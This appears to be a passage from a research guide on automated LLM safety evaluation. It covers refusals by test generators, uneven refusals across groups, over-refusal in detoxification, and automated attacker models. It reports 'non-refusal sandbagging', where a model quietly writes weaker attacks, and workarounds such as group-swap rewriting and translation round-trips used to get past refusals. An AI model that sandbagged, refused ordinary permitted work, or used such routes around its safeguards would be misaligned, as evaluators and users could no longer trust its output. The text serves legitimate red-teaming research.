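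Gemini 3.8 Flash would have caused a different problem as the judge. AfriGuard compares how models behave in African languages and in English, and this judge lost about 36% of verdicts on unsafe prompts in one case and 5% in the other. Since the missing verdicts could all be failures or all be passes, the possible values for the two failure rates would span about 36 and 5 percentage points. A large apparent difference between languages could therefore come entirely from the missing verdicts.

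### Which groups a model will write about

Tests for hateful output need prompts about many groups of people. Khorramrouz and Levy (2025), in *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models*, measured whether models refuse harmful requests equally often for every group. They took 800 harmful requests from an existing dataset, such as one for a dialogue that belittles a group, and made 41 versions of each, changing only the group named. This gave 32,800 requests covering groups defined by gender, sexual orientation, religion or nationality.

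GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 70B and Gemini 1.5 Pro all refused most often when the target was Jews or Muslims and least often when it was Taoists. For each model, Mexicans were among the three most refused nationalities, while Americans, Canadians and French people were among the least refused. Llama and Gemini complied least with requests about transgender people. The differences were statistically significant for every model and attribute except gender in GPT-4o.

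Khorramrouz and Levy studied the models as targets, but their requests closely resemble those a test generator gets when it has to write hateful material. The models date from 2024, and the study does not show that current ones have the same preferences. For Gemini, the researchers compared a run with the adjustable content filters off to one with the filters blocking only high-probability harm. The mix of responses hardly changed, which suggests that most refusals came from the model's training. An endpoint with relaxed filters would have done little to even out the refusals.

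The study is more reliable on full refusals than on partial ones, where a model does the task but adds a disclaimer or an ethical warning. Its automatic labels matched human labels with an F1 of about 98% for full refusals, but only 52% to 58% for compliance and 53% to 55% for partial refusals. The distinction matters to an evaluator because a disclaimer in a test prompt could alert the target model to the harm.

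Breaking a test set down by single groups can also hide gaps where groups overlap. When Khorramrouz and Levy combined a transgender identity with a nationality or religion that models seldom refused, the refusal rate often rose well above the rate for that nationality or religion alone. A test set could therefore have plenty of prompts about Americans and some about transgender people, but hardly any about transgender Americans.

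### Which texts a model will work on

Severity matters as well. In hate-speech detoxification, a model rewrites an abusive text in neutral language without changing its meaning. The request is harmless, but the model has to read hateful material. Im, Yuan and Färber gave this task to nine models, using about 47,000 English texts from three datasets (*Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models for Hate Speech Detoxification*, 2026). They counted a response as a refusal if the model declined or added unnecessary moral advice.

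Refusal rates ran from 2.7%, for Qwen3 30B on one dataset, to 32.5%, for Mixtral on another. In 24 of the 27 combinations of model and dataset, the refused texts were more toxic than the average text in the dataset, according to an automatic toxicity classifier. The exceptions were Mistral on two datasets and Gemma 2 9B on one.

Refusals also depended on whom the text was about. Im and colleagues divided each category's share of the refused texts by its share of all texts, so a value above 1 means that models refused the category more than average. The ratio was 1.63 for nationality, 1.49 for religion, 1.36 for political ideology and 0.81 for gender and sex. The low ratio for gender and sex is consistent with the high refusal rates for transgender people in Khorramrouz and Levy's study, because a broad category that includes men and women can have a low average while one group within it has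 a high rate.

Refusal rates also varied by language, though each language had its own dataset, so the texts may explain some of the difference. Gemma 2 9B refused more than 40% of the Spanish texts, while GPT-4o mini refused 0.44% of the Chinese ones. Most languages had lower refusal rates than English. In the AfriGuard judge tests, however, the two models with high refusal rates refused more in African languages than in English. An evaluator therefore can't assume that a generator's refusal rate in English will hold in another language, where it may be higher or lower.

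The study shows that models can refuse unevenly even when the purpose is to reduce harm. An evaluator who tells a generator that the prompts are for safety research may therefore still get an uneven set. The study covered detoxification rather than test writing, and a model that refuses to clean up a toxic text might refuse even more often to write one.

### What uneven refusals do to coverage

If each text belongs to only one category, Im and colleagues' ratio for a category equals its refusal rate divided by the overall refusal rate. A generator with the same ratios that refuses 20% of requests overall would refuse 32.6% of requests about nationality (0.20 × 1.63) and 16.2% of those about gender (0.20 × 0.81). An evaluator who planned 100 prompts in each category would get about 67 on nationality and 84 on gender. These estimates are rough, because the published ratios are averages over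 nine models and three datasets, and a text could have several labels.

The missing prompts can raise or lower the measured failure rate. Suppose an evaluator plans 100 prompts about Mexicans and 100 about French people, but the generator refuses to write 60 of the first set and 20 of the second, leaving 40 and 80.

| Target's failure rate, Mexicans | Target's failure rate, French people | Rate over planned prompts | Measured rate |
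|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5% | 12.5% | 10% |
| 5% | 20% | 12.5% | 15% |

In the second row, the target is most careful about the same group as the generator, which makes the target look less safe than it is. This could easily happen if both models had similar safety training. The same can happen with severity. The severity-group calculation in the previous section assumed that severe prompts cause more failures, but a target may refuse blatant requests and answer subtler ones. Losing the blatant prompts would then raise its measured failure rate. A filtered generator can therefore make a target look safer or less safe than it is, and an evaluator cannot tell which from the generator's refusals alone.

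Even if the average happens to be right, the evaluator learns less about the groups with fewer prompts. If the target fails on none of 100 prompts about a group, the evaluator can be 95% confident that its failure rate for that group is below 3%. With 40 prompts, the limit is 7.2%. Reporting "no failures" for both groups would hide this difference.

### What researchers have not yet counted

A brief search of papers from 2025 and 2026 found none that reports how many safety prompts a generator refused to write. AfriGuard comes closest, but it reports refusals and quality filtering together. Deniz and colleagues report that 4,656 safety prompts passed validation. They kept 1,768 of these in the final benchmark and dropped the rest because they were, for example, too easy or too similar to other prompts. Their generation statistics do not list refusals.

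The search also found no direct comparison of test sets written by filtered and unfiltered generators. In the pipeline Deniz and colleagues used, a generator wrote prompts, a panel of three small models answered them, and the results guided the next round. When they replaced the panel with three stronger models, which refused 76.8% of the prompts instead of 58.6%, the final ranking of targets stayed almost unchanged. But the panel only gave feedback on difficulty, so the experiment does not show what would happen if a different model wrote the prompts.

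Researchers have measured uneven refusals on closely related tasks, and one team reports that refusals affected its choice of generator. The resulting test sets could plausibly give different scores, but none of these studies measured the difference.

### Filling the gaps

One remedy is to have people write the categories and some of the prompts, including the severe cases that a model avoids. AfriGuard's taxonomy shows that outside experts can add categories that models barely recognise. However, this costs money and exposes the writers to harmful material. Azime and colleagues used generated prompts partly to spare participants direct and repeated contact with such content. If people write only a few examples and a model expands them, the model can still soften the new versions. Existing human-written sets avoid this problem, but the target models may have seen them in training. *STAR-1*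 pooled 529,816 human-written, machine-generated and template-based prompts from 18 sources. Even a pool that size can have gaps if all the sources avoid the same topics.

Reports of real incidents give a generator material it might not have proposed itself. Deniz and colleagues took documented cases from AIAAIC, a public repository of AI incidents and controversies, and had a model write prompts based on them. These prompts make up 830 of the 1,768 safety prompts in the final benchmark. Incident reports cover only recorded past harms, so they are little use for testing new dangers. A model also still turns each report into a prompt, so it can still soften the content. AfriGuard instead used reports to check scenarios, looking for news articles and Facebook posts about similar cases when native speakers disagreed about whether a scenario was realistic.

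Deniz and colleagues also had two people label a sample of 200 safety prompts as safe, borderline or unsafe. Some prompts were ambiguous, such as a request for a phishing email described as security training. The borderline label makes this check more sensitive to softening than AfriGuard's two labels, because the labellers can mark a prompt that has been softened from unsafe to borderline.

Templates make it possible to write the same prompts for every group. Once a person has approved a sentence with a blank in it, ordinary code can insert each of the 41 groups, without involving a model that might refuse. But Khorramrouz and Levy had to choose short, generic requests, because longer ones contained details that fitted only one group. Their templates therefore leave out abuse that draws on a particular group's history or stereotypes. Also, 87% of the dataset they started from was synthetic,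 so any topic missing from that material would be missing from the templates too.

The choice of templates can also determine the result. Deniz and colleagues tested whether models would reveal private information from legal and medical documents, using six fixed types of request. On average, models leaked the information in 93.9% of cases when asked to paraphrase the document and in 14.9% when the request looked like a database query.

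If a model refuses to write a test prompt about one group, a possible workaround is to have it write about a group it accepts and then ask it to change the group. Khorramrouz and Levy tried this with Llama 3.1 70B, as an attack on the model's safeguards, and it worked in about 90% of the cases they checked. However, when they looked at cases where their annotators disagreed, they found that some of the rewritten texts were milder than the originals. For example, a joke mocking heterosexuals became a gentle one about an asexual person with a reusable water bottle.

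Translation has a similar weakness. Im and colleagues translated English hate speech into Chinese, had GPT-4o mini detoxify it, and translated the result back. On one dataset, this cut refusals from 11.78% to 1.09%. The final texts kept some of the original meaning, but a test prompt must also keep its severity, which could change in either translation.

An evaluator can also use generators from several developers, which helps when they refuse different requests. If one generator refuses 60% of requests in a category and another refuses 50%, the share that both refuse is 30% if the refusals are independent, but 50% if the second refuses only requests that the first also refuses. Khorramrouz and Levy's results suggest that real models fall somewhere in between. GPT-4o was especially likely to refuse requests about Chinese people and Iranians, while Llama more often refused those about Ethiopians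 and Congolese people, so each could fulfil some requests that the other refused. But all the models had high refusal rates for Mexicans, Jews and Muslims, and adding another similar model would help much less there.

If several models generate the prompts and the most permissive one writes most of the severe ones, a difference between mild and severe prompts may partly reflect that model's style. The evaluator can reduce this problem by having every model attempt every category and severity level, and by recording which model wrote each prompt. A later section covers the results Bloom's developers got from trying different models in the ideation stage.

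## Running an automated attacker

An automated attacker reads each of the target's answers and writes its next message in response, which a fixed list of prompts cannot do. *Red Teaming Attack (Multi-Turn)*, part of the documentation for PyRIT, Microsoft's red-teaming toolkit, describes the basic loop. The attacker model gets a goal and writes a message, which the program sends to the target. A scorer, here another language model, checks whether the reply meets the goal. The attacker keeps writing messages until a reply meets the goal or the turns run out.

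### Turns without an attack

If the attacker declined to write one of its messages, some programs would send the refusal to the target as if it were an attack. The target would answer politely, and the scorer would correctly find nothing harmful. Other programs would skip the turn but still count it towards the limit. Either way, the conversation would use up a turn without a success, as if the target had resisted a real attack.

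A scorer that uses only the target's reply cannot distinguish a failed attack from a turn with no attack. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026), which reviews 76 red-teaming studies, describes one scoring rule that counts any response containing a phrase from a list of typical refusals as an unsuccessful attack. The rule has no separate result for turns in which the attacker sent no attack.

PyRIT requires the attacker to run on an "LLM endpoint without serious content moderation or other kinds of safety filtering mechanisms". Even without filters, the model may refuse requests because of its training. PyRIT's printed summary of a run lists the goal, the number of turns, the outcome and the scorer's reasons, but not attacker refusals. To find refusals, the evaluator has to read the messages printed below the summary.

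### The ADVERSA experiment

*ADVERSA* (Owiredu-Ashley, 2026) recorded attacker refusals separately. The experiment tested three targets (Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2) on five harmful goals, with one conversation of up to ten rounds for each target and goal, or 15 in total. Owiredu-Ashley trained a version of Llama 3.1 70B as the attacker because GPT-4 had refused about 85% of attack-writing requests in preliminary tests. GPT-4 dates from 2023, so that figure is now mainly of historical interest.

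The three targets also served as judges. They scored each reply from 1 (outright refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and an attack counted as successful if at least two judges gave a 4 or higher. This happened in four conversations, three in the first round and one in the second.

The trained attacker still refused three times, always in conversations with Gemini. Two refusals concerned one malicious-code goal and the third concerned another. Each time, the program logged the refusal, sent nothing to the target and went on to the next round.

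Owiredu-Ashley writes that the attacker refused on 3 of Gemini's "10 possible attack turns", but five conversations of up to ten rounds allow as many as 50. The reported average of 8.2 rounds per Gemini conversation implies 41 rounds, so the attacker refused on about 7% of them, not 30%. Across all three targets, the same calculation gives 115 rounds and 112 delivered attacks. At three judge calls per attack, 112 attacks match the paper's total of roughly 336 calls.

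| Target | Rounds | Attacker refusals | Delivered attacks | Successful conversations | Unsuccessful, ten attacks | Unsuccessful, fewer than ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 32 | 0 | 32 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 41 | 3 | 38 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 42 | 0 | 42 | 1 | 4 | 0 |

Claude received the fewest attacks only because two of its conversations ended with a successful attack in the first round. A low total therefore doesn't necessarily mean that a target had an easier test. A target received the full test if each of its unsuccessful conversations contained ten attacks. Two of Gemini's unsuccessful conversations had only eight and nine.

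Owiredu-Ashley concludes that the refusals inflated Gemini's apparent resistance. This is possible, but the data do not show it. If all the missing attacks would have failed, the attacker's success rate against Gemini is 1 in 5. If one missing attack in each of the two short conversations would have worked, the rate is 3 in 5. The lower figure seems more likely, since the other 17 attacks in those two conversations failed.

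The small sample is a bigger problem. With five conversations per target, the 95% confidence interval is about 1% to 72% for one success and 5% to 85% for two, so the experiment cannot rank the targets. The researcher, who worked alone, had planned 6,000 conversations but could not afford to run them.

The paper suggests that the wording of Gemini's refusals may have triggered the attacker's remaining safety training, but this is untested. If it is right, how a target refuses can reduce the number of attacks it receives, so the test would not be equal even with the same attacker for every target.

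### Attacker drift

An attacker can also stop attacking without refusing. In preliminary runs of 30 turns, Owiredu-Ashley's attacker gradually abandoned its goal after about 15 turns and began to copy the target's helpful tone. Between turns 20 and 30, it was thanking the target for its insights. Owiredu-Ashley calls this *attacker drift* and suggests that it happens because the attacker had learned from single-message examples, whereas a long conversation fills up with the target's courteous replies. For the main experiment, Owiredu-Ashley reduced the limit to ten rounds and instructed the attacker to keep pursuing its goal.

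Drift is harder to detect than refusal because the attacker returns an ordinary message, with no refusal phrase or stop reason to search for. The ADVERSA judges received the goal and the target's latest reply, but not the attacker's message. If the attacker sends a thank-you note, the target's friendly answer contains nothing harmful, so it would probably get a low score, just as a refusal of a real attack would.

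This makes one of the paper's findings hard to interpret. In the unsuccessful conversations, scores settled at 1 or 2 by rounds six to ten, which Owiredu-Ashley considers consistent with targets becoming firmer under repeated attack. A drifting attacker would produce the same pattern. Drift had appeared only after 15 turns, and these conversations were shorter, which counts against drift as the explanation. However, the paper gives no count of off-goal messages in the main experiment, and Owiredu-Ashley shares the attack prompts only on request, so most readers cannot check.

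### Refusal rates of newer attackers

Rahman, Rohde and colleagues (2026) also had trouble finding a model that would write attacks. In *ATTCK-R*, they report that most of the models they tried refused, even when told that the task was red teaming, and only the Qwen-3 models complied consistently. When Llama 3.3 70B was the attacker, it produced usable attacks for only 16%, 21% and 17% of 100 goals against three targets. The researchers therefore warn that their results may not hold for other attackers.

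Kang, Rawls and colleagues (2026) measured refusals by GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in *The Target Agent Is Its Own Best Critic but a Poor Proposer*. They attacked AI agents in simulated workplaces, where an attack succeeded only if the agent carried out the harmful action. After each failed attempt, the target explained what had stopped the attack, and either a separate session of the same model or the target's own session wrote the next attack. Refusals occurred on 13.9% of tasks when a separate session wrote it and on 47.8% when the target's own session did. The attack success rate was 63.2% with a separate session and 46.2% with the target's own.

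Refusal rates varied widely around these averages. In OpenClaw, a framework for running agents, GPT-5.1 almost never refused when a separate session wrote the attacks, but it refused on 84% of tasks when the target's own session wrote them. In OpenAI's Agents SDK, another framework, the same model refused on only 3.6% of tasks in its own session. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused on 71% to 80% of tasks in every arrangement. An evaluator therefore can't rely on a refusal rate from someone else's set-up, even for the same model. Kang and colleagues also say they still need to specify their criteria for detecting refusals, so the exact figures are uncertain.

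A model that rarely refuses to write attacks may still write weak ones. In the Agents SDK, the success rate of direct attacks fell from 85.5% to 60.6% when the target's own session wrote them, although it rarely refused. Kang and colleagues infer that the model wrote weaker or incomplete attacks, which would be a case of softened output. They call this "non-refusal sandbagging" but do not claim to know the cause. They also note that a target's measured robustness may partly reflect the behaviour of the model writing the attacks.

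*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) reports how often models refused to carry out hacking tasks themselves. The refusal rate was 6% for GPT-5, 33% for GPT-5.1 and 56% for GPT-5.4, so an evaluator who upgrades to a newer attacker may get one that refuses more often. However, the rate fell from 14% of runs for Claude Opus 4.5 to 10% for Claude Opus 4.6. One Qwen model refused 62%, 0% and 78% of runs in three different experiments. The study was testing the attacking model itself, so refusals were a finding rather than a measurement error. The researchers report success rates both with and without the refused runs, which would also suit studies that use an attacker to test a separate target.

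The choice of attacker can change a result a lot. In *CART*, Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2026) tested one target, Kimi K2.6, with every pairing of seven attackers and seven judges. The target's average failure rate ranged from 12.7% with Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview as the attacker to 57.8% with GPT-5.5. The attacker accounted for 73.9% of the variation between pairings and the judge for 5.6%, though they ran each pairing only once.

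Refusals may explain part of that range, but the study does not separate them from lack of skill. The least effective attacker was a preview version of the Gemini model that refused so often in Kang and colleagues' tests. But many of the CART tests looked for faults such as invented facts, and an attacker has little reason to refuse to look for those. *GPT-Red* (2026) leaves the same uncertainty. An attacker that OpenAI trained for the job had a higher average success rate than either human testers or general-purpose models, but it may have been more skilled, more willing to attack, or both.

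### Counting delivered attacks

Chouldechova and colleagues point out that an attack success rate usually measures the share of goals the attacker achieved, not the share of attacks that worked. A failed goal therefore counts the same whether the target received ten attacks or none. They add that researchers often cannot correct such problems afterwards unless the logs are very detailed.

The evaluator should therefore record what happened on every planned turn. A *delivered attack* is a message that reached the target and pursued the goal. If a turn had no delivered attack, the evaluator should log the reason: the attacker refused, a filter blocked the message, a service error occurred, or the message drifted off the goal. Only the last requires a person or another model to read what the attacker wrote.

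Service errors need their own label, separate from refusals. In *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?*, Erdem (2026) had four models try to break into a deliberately vulnerable server, with 100 runs each. An early draft reported a 42% refusal rate for Claude Sonnet 4. Erdem then checked the logs and found that all 91 supposed refusals were error messages from Anthropic's overloaded servers, which the program had mislabelled.

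The errors still cut short 39 of Claude's 100 runs, but they are less likely than refusals to bias the result because they have little to do with content.

The evaluator can then limit each conversation by delivered attacks rather than turns. If the limit is ten, an unsuccessful conversation ends after the tenth delivered attack. When the attacker refuses, the program asks again or gives the turn to a second attacker, up to a fixed number of tries. If the tries run out before the target has received ten attacks, the evaluator marks the goal as incomplete rather than resisted. Goals that the attacker always refuses will stay incomplete.

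Retrying can also make the attacks milder. If an attacker refuses to write severe messages but accepts mild ones, repeated requests will tend to produce a mild one, which the log will record as a delivered attack. Rahman and colleagues saw a similar pattern without retries. The conversations that Llama 3.3 completed were typically weak because it often refused to write the stronger attacks. The count of delivered attacks therefore needs a severity check on at least a sample of them.

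A drawback of replacing the attacker is that the second model may be more or less skilled than the first. The evaluator should use the same replacement rule for every target and record which model wrote each message. In *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026), researchers used one uncensored open model against Claude Fable 5 and a newer one against Fable 5.1. They acknowledge that this compares pairs of target and attacker, not just the two targets. A later section covers the risks of uncensored attackers.

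Reports should break down refusal counts by target and by category of harm, because an average can hide where the refusals were concentrated. In ADVERSA, the attacker refused on 2.6% of all rounds, but on 7% of rounds against Gemini and 15% (3 of 20) of the rounds for Gemini's two malicious-code goals. Gemini's result on malicious code is therefore less certain than the other two targets' results.

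## Simulating users who are angry, dishonest or in distress

An attacker model can use any message that gets prohibited output from the target, but a simulated user has to behave as a particular kind of person would, which is harder to check.

### Instructions for a simulated user

Developers train chat models to write the assistant's side of a conversation, so an evaluator has to reverse the role, usually with a prompt that tells the model to act as the user and gives it a goal, a description of the person and rules about style. The prompt in *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) is typical. It describes the model as a user simulator with a goal to reach through an AI assistant, and states that real users make typos and tend to be lazy because typing takes effort. A program then passes messages between the simulator and the model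 being tested.

Playing a character seems to make models less likely to refuse. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) repeated classic psychology experiments with language models as participants. The models refused some socially sensitive tasks, but far less often with either of the two personas tested than with no persona. A simulated user always has a persona, so refusals are probably a smaller problem in user simulation than in test generation.

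Softening lowers the measured failure rate here, as it does with test prompts. It can also build up over a conversation. If the customer's first complaint is mild, the assistant will probably reply in a friendly way, which gives the simulator less reason to write an angry second message.

Refusals can also return in long conversations. In *Persistent Personas?* (2025), models with an assigned persona at first complied with more harmful requests than models without one. As the conversation went on, they refused more often and drifted back towards their ordinary behaviour. A simulated user may therefore be least convincing at the end of a long test, when a user in escalating distress would send the most severe messages.

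### How well models play villains

Some of the most direct evidence on softening comes from fiction. In *Too Good to be Bad* (2025), Yi, Jiang and colleagues at Tencent and Sun Yat-Sen University built the Moral RolePlay benchmark. It has 800 characters from 325 scenes, with 200 at each of four moral levels. They told each model that it was an expert actor, gave it a character profile and a scene, and asked it to continue in the character's voice.

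A language model then compared the result with the character's assigned traits, listed the inconsistencies and gave each one between 1 and 5 points. The score for fidelity was

S = 5 − 0.5 × D − 0.1 × Dm + 0.15 × T

where D is the total number of points, Dm is the largest single deduction and T is the number of turns the character speaks. The last term makes up for the fact that a longer performance has more room for errors.

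| Moral level | Average fidelity |
|---|---|
| 1. Moral paragons, such as Jean Valjean | 3.21 |
| 2. Flawed but good people | 3.14 |
| 3. Egoists, who put their own interests first | 2.71 |
| 4. Villains, who set out to harm others | 2.62 |

Most of the drop comes between the flawed-but-good characters and the egoists. The drop from egoists to villains is only another 0.09 points. This is a problem for ordinary evaluations, because a customer who lies to get a refund is an egoist rather than a villain.

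The errors sometimes made a character more aggressive instead of milder. In one scene, Maeve, a manipulative fairy queen, tries to talk her way into the tower of Erawan, a suspicious and calculating king. GLM-4.6, the best model at playing villains, wrote a tense battle of wits. Claude Opus 4.1, with its reasoning mode on, wrote a shouting match in which Maeve insults Erawan and he threatens to send her back in pieces. The shouting match would be an easier test for a target model, because an open insult is easier to recognise than a lie.

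The scores for individual traits support this. Among villains, the traits with the largest deductions included hypocrisy (3.55), deceit (3.54) and selfishness (3.52), compared with 3.33 for cruelty. One of the easiest villains to play was Francis Begbie from *Trainspotting*, who is violent and impulsive. A simulated user who shouts may therefore be more convincing than one who deceives.

These differences are small on the benchmark's scale. A one-point inconsistency lowers the score by 0.6 points if it is the only one, which is about the gap between paragons and villains. Four extra turns of speech raise the score by 0.6 points, so a difference in length could produce a gap that large.

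A bigger weakness is that a model did the rating. If models represent the way a manipulative person talks poorly, they also judge it poorly. In the scene with Maeve, the rater took four points off GLM-4.6's version, partly because it rated her impersonation of Erawan's brother as out of character, even though she takes on other people's shapes in that scene of the original story.

A later study makes it less likely that the pattern comes only from the rater. Jun, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying and Mitigating Bottlenecks in Role-Playing Agents*, tested five open models on 211 characters. All five played immoral characters worse than moral ones, in interviews and in longer scenes. GPT-4o did the scoring, but human ratings showed the same trend. The character's fame and the profile's format (structured list or narrative) made little difference.

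Jun and colleagues also rewrote profiles to reverse a character's morals. In the longer scenes, turning moral characters immoral lowered Qwen3-235B's score by 22.17 points, but turning immoral characters moral raised it by only 3.47. If only morality had changed, the two changes in score should be closer in size. Perhaps the rewriting made some profiles less coherent, which would lower scores in both cases.

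### Simulated customers and real ones

How well a model plays a fictional villain is only indirect evidence of how well it simulates a customer. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence, using τ-bench, a test of customer service agents for airlines and online shops. A language model normally plays the customer. The researchers had 451 people play the customer instead and compared them with 31 simulators on the same 165 tasks, with the same agent, GPT-5.2.

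The simulated customers were more polite and less blunt than people. About 49% of GPT-4o's messages contained polite language, compared with 15.3% of people's, and only 1% were short, compared with 29% of people's. When the agent let them down, people wrote things like "This is ridiculous", while simulators more often tried another approach, such as offering their email address instead. The simulators also tended to give all the relevant details at once, while people gave them bit by bit.

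This usually made the agent look better. It completed 63.6% of tasks with people and up to 77.8% with simulators, so the easiest simulated customer cut the failure rate by more than a third. These figures come from an automatic check of the shop's or airline's database. People judged 70.6% of the conversations that failed this check to be successful, so the bias is in the benchmark score and may not carry over to customer satisfaction.

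The people in this study were also acting, since they were paid to take part and told which flight to book or which item to return. Customers with real problems might be angrier, in which case the study understates the gap.

*Towards Real-world Human Behavior Simulation* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by using three months of activity records from 200 users of Kuaishou, a Chinese video platform that also sells goods. A model received a user's profile, history and current situation, and had to predict what the user would do or write next.

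In customer service conversations, real users often expressed strong negative emotions, while simulated users were mostly neutral or positive. Chen and colleagues call this a "utopian" tendency. Claude Sonnet 4.5 labelled the emotions, so this result also depends on a model's judgement. The real gap is probably larger than reported, because the researchers had already removed interactions that a model flagged as harmful, including hate speech and violence.

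The simulated users were also too similar to each other. Among real users, variation within one person's history was about 0.29 times the variation between people. For simulated users, the ratio was between 0.7 and 0.87. An evaluator who writes 100 different customer profiles may therefore get customers who behave much alike, with hardly any of the rare difficult ones.

A simulator can be harder for an assistant to deal with without being more realistic. In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) trained a model called UserLM-8b to write the user's side of real conversations with ChatGPT. When it replaced a simulator based on GPT-4o, the tested assistant's score on coding and maths problems fell from 74.6% to 57.4%. The researchers conclude that simulating users more realistically gives a more realistic estimate of the assistant's performance.

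Zhou and colleagues also tested UserLM-8b, which scored 62.0 out of 100 on their overall index of similarity to people, compared with 71.2 for GPT-4o and 92.7 for human participants. It sometimes introduced itself as the customer service agent. Agents completed fewer tasks with it than with people, which Zhou and colleagues attributed to its difficulty in following complex instructions. A simulated user can lower a target's score by being realistically vague or by being confused, and evaluators can't tell which from the score alone.

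### Pushback

Not all simulators are too agreeable. In *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?*, Huang (2026) took real ChatGPT conversations in which the assistant clearly challenged or endorsed something the user believed, had several models write the user's next message, and compared these messages with what the real users wrote. A message counted as pushback if it doubted or disputed what the assistant said, or insisted on the user's position.

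| Who wrote the reply | Pushback after a challenge | Pushback after an endorsement |
|---|---|---|
| Real users | 20.5% | 8.2% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 27.1% | 27.1% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 33.8% | 25.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 50.0% | 33.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 43.4% | 23.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.5% | 7.1% |

Four of the five simulators pushed back more than real users. GPT-6 Luna, the main simulator in the study, pushed back equally often whether the assistant had agreed or disagreed with it. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 increased their pushback after disagreement about as much as real users did, but their baseline rate was much higher. Huang ran the Claude models on only 200 conversations, so their figures are less certain.

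Luna's response depended most on whether the assistant was right. After a challenge, Luna pushed back 21.1% of the time if a judge model considered the assistant correct and 48.8% if not. Real users pushed back 19.3% and 23.8% of the time, respectively. In one conversation, a user argued that, as seen from outside, nothing ever falls into a black hole, and the assistant agreed. The real user then repeated the argument, while Luna, playing the same user, explained why it was wrong.

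This matters for tests of sycophancy, which measure whether the target abandons a correct answer under pressure. Suppose the target challenges users 100 times and is right 80 times. At Luna's rates, it faces about 17 objections when it is right and 10 when it is wrong, so it should give way to 37% of the objections. With real users, that share would be 24%. A target that always gives in would therefore look less sycophantic with Luna than with real users.

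These results depend heavily on automatic labels, because Huang worked alone and used models to identify the pushback. When two other models did the labelling, one set of labels also showed Luna to be less sensitive to disagreement than real users, but the other showed almost no difference.

### What better instructions can change

One way to correct an overly polite simulator is to tell it to be less polite. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) limited the simulated customer to one or two polite expressions per conversation. On 18 customer service tasks, the agent's success rate fell from 50.0% to 46.7%, and 11 tasks moved to a different difficulty group. This suggests that tone alone has a modest effect on the average success rate, though some tasks may have changed groups because of chance variation between runs.

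Strict rules seem to work better than a description of the person. *Back in Style* (2026) gave personas to GPT-5 mini, with lists of what it must and must not do. Without the lists, the score for how closely its messages followed each persona's style fell from 0.619 to 0.489, and the personas drifted towards the same helpful voice.

A simulator that follows its instructions more closely may still be less like a real person. Zhou and colleagues also wrote a prompt for GPT-5 mini based on the differences they had found between simulated and real customers. Some features of the simulated customers became more realistic, but the overall similarity index on 50 tasks fell from 70.9 to 64.6. The agent's success rates with simulated customers also moved further from its success rates with real ones.

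Giving the simulator real examples also has limits. Huang showed Luna messages that real users had written in similar situations. Luna's overall rate of pushback moved closer to theirs, but it still pushed back about equally often after challenges and endorsements. It worked better to tell Luna to use only knowledge the user had shown and to react to whether the assistant agreed. This made Luna more sensitive to disagreement, mostly because it stopped correcting its own character's mistakes. It still disputed about half of the challenges that the judge considered wrong.

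### Safety training or assistant training?

Yi and colleagues attribute models' poor portrayals of villains to safety training, and Chen and colleagues attribute overly positive simulated customers partly to alignment. Neither team tested its explanation. Another explanation is that developers train these models to be helpful assistants, a role that involves being patient and cooperative even when nothing harmful is involved. This matters in practice because an evaluator can switch off a content filter or obtain a model with less safety training and still have a model that behaves like an assistant.

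The customer service results fit the second explanation better. A curt customer who wants to change a flight is not asking for anything that safety training forbids. Luna's habit of correcting its own character is also to be expected from an assistant. Training against rude or hostile output could still contribute to the politeness.

Some of Yi and colleagues' figures don't fit their explanation well. The deduction for loyalty was 3.74 among villains and 3.43 among moral paragons, both higher than the 3.33 for cruelty among villains, and there is no obvious reason why safety training would suppress loyalty. The researchers describe the Claude models as strongly safety-trained, but the drop in these models' scores from flawed-but-good characters to egoists was close to the average of 0.43 points. Claude Sonnet 4.5 dropped 0.48 and Claude Opus 4.1 dropped 0.45. The largest drops were for Qwen3-Max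 (0.65) and Grok 4 (0.56).

Jeong, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector*, looked for the assistant role in a model's internal activations. They had Qwen 3.5 9B reflect on 720 real conversations, once from the user's perspective and once from the assistant's. They then subtracted the average activations for the assistant from the average for the user, which gave a direction that represents the difference between the two roles.

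Adding this direction while the model was writing made its messages shorter and more casual. Its requests' average rating for similarity to real users, on a scale from 1 to 5, rose from 1.51 to 3.76. Subtracting the direction lowered the rating to 1.05. The researchers also extracted directions for 20 traits typical of assistants. Most of these pointed away from the user direction, above all "accommodating", "rational" and "cooperative", although the relationships were fairly weak.

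The same change made the model more likely to predict that a user would leave. For real conversations that users had abandoned, it predicted this in 48% of cases without the added direction and in 67% with the strongest version. However, it predicted exactly when the user would leave only 4.4% of the time in both conditions.

This is good evidence that the assistant role is part of the problem, but it does not rule out safety training as a cause. The training that made the model an assistant may have taught helpfulness, tone and harmlessness together, so a direction that separates "user" from "assistant" could reflect all three.

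Base models, which have learned to predict text but have had no assistant training, offer another comparison. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) argues that they capture the variety of human language better, because later training pushes a model towards a single voice. The experiments so far give mixed results:

- *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap* compared the base and finished versions of Qwen3.5-4B on a writing task. On one measure of distance from real users' behaviour, the base version scored 0.557 and the finished version 0.609, a small advantage for the base model.
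- Naous and colleagues found that a base model was the better starting point for training a user simulator. Without that extra training, however, the base version of Llama 3 8B was worse than the finished one at predicting what real users wrote.
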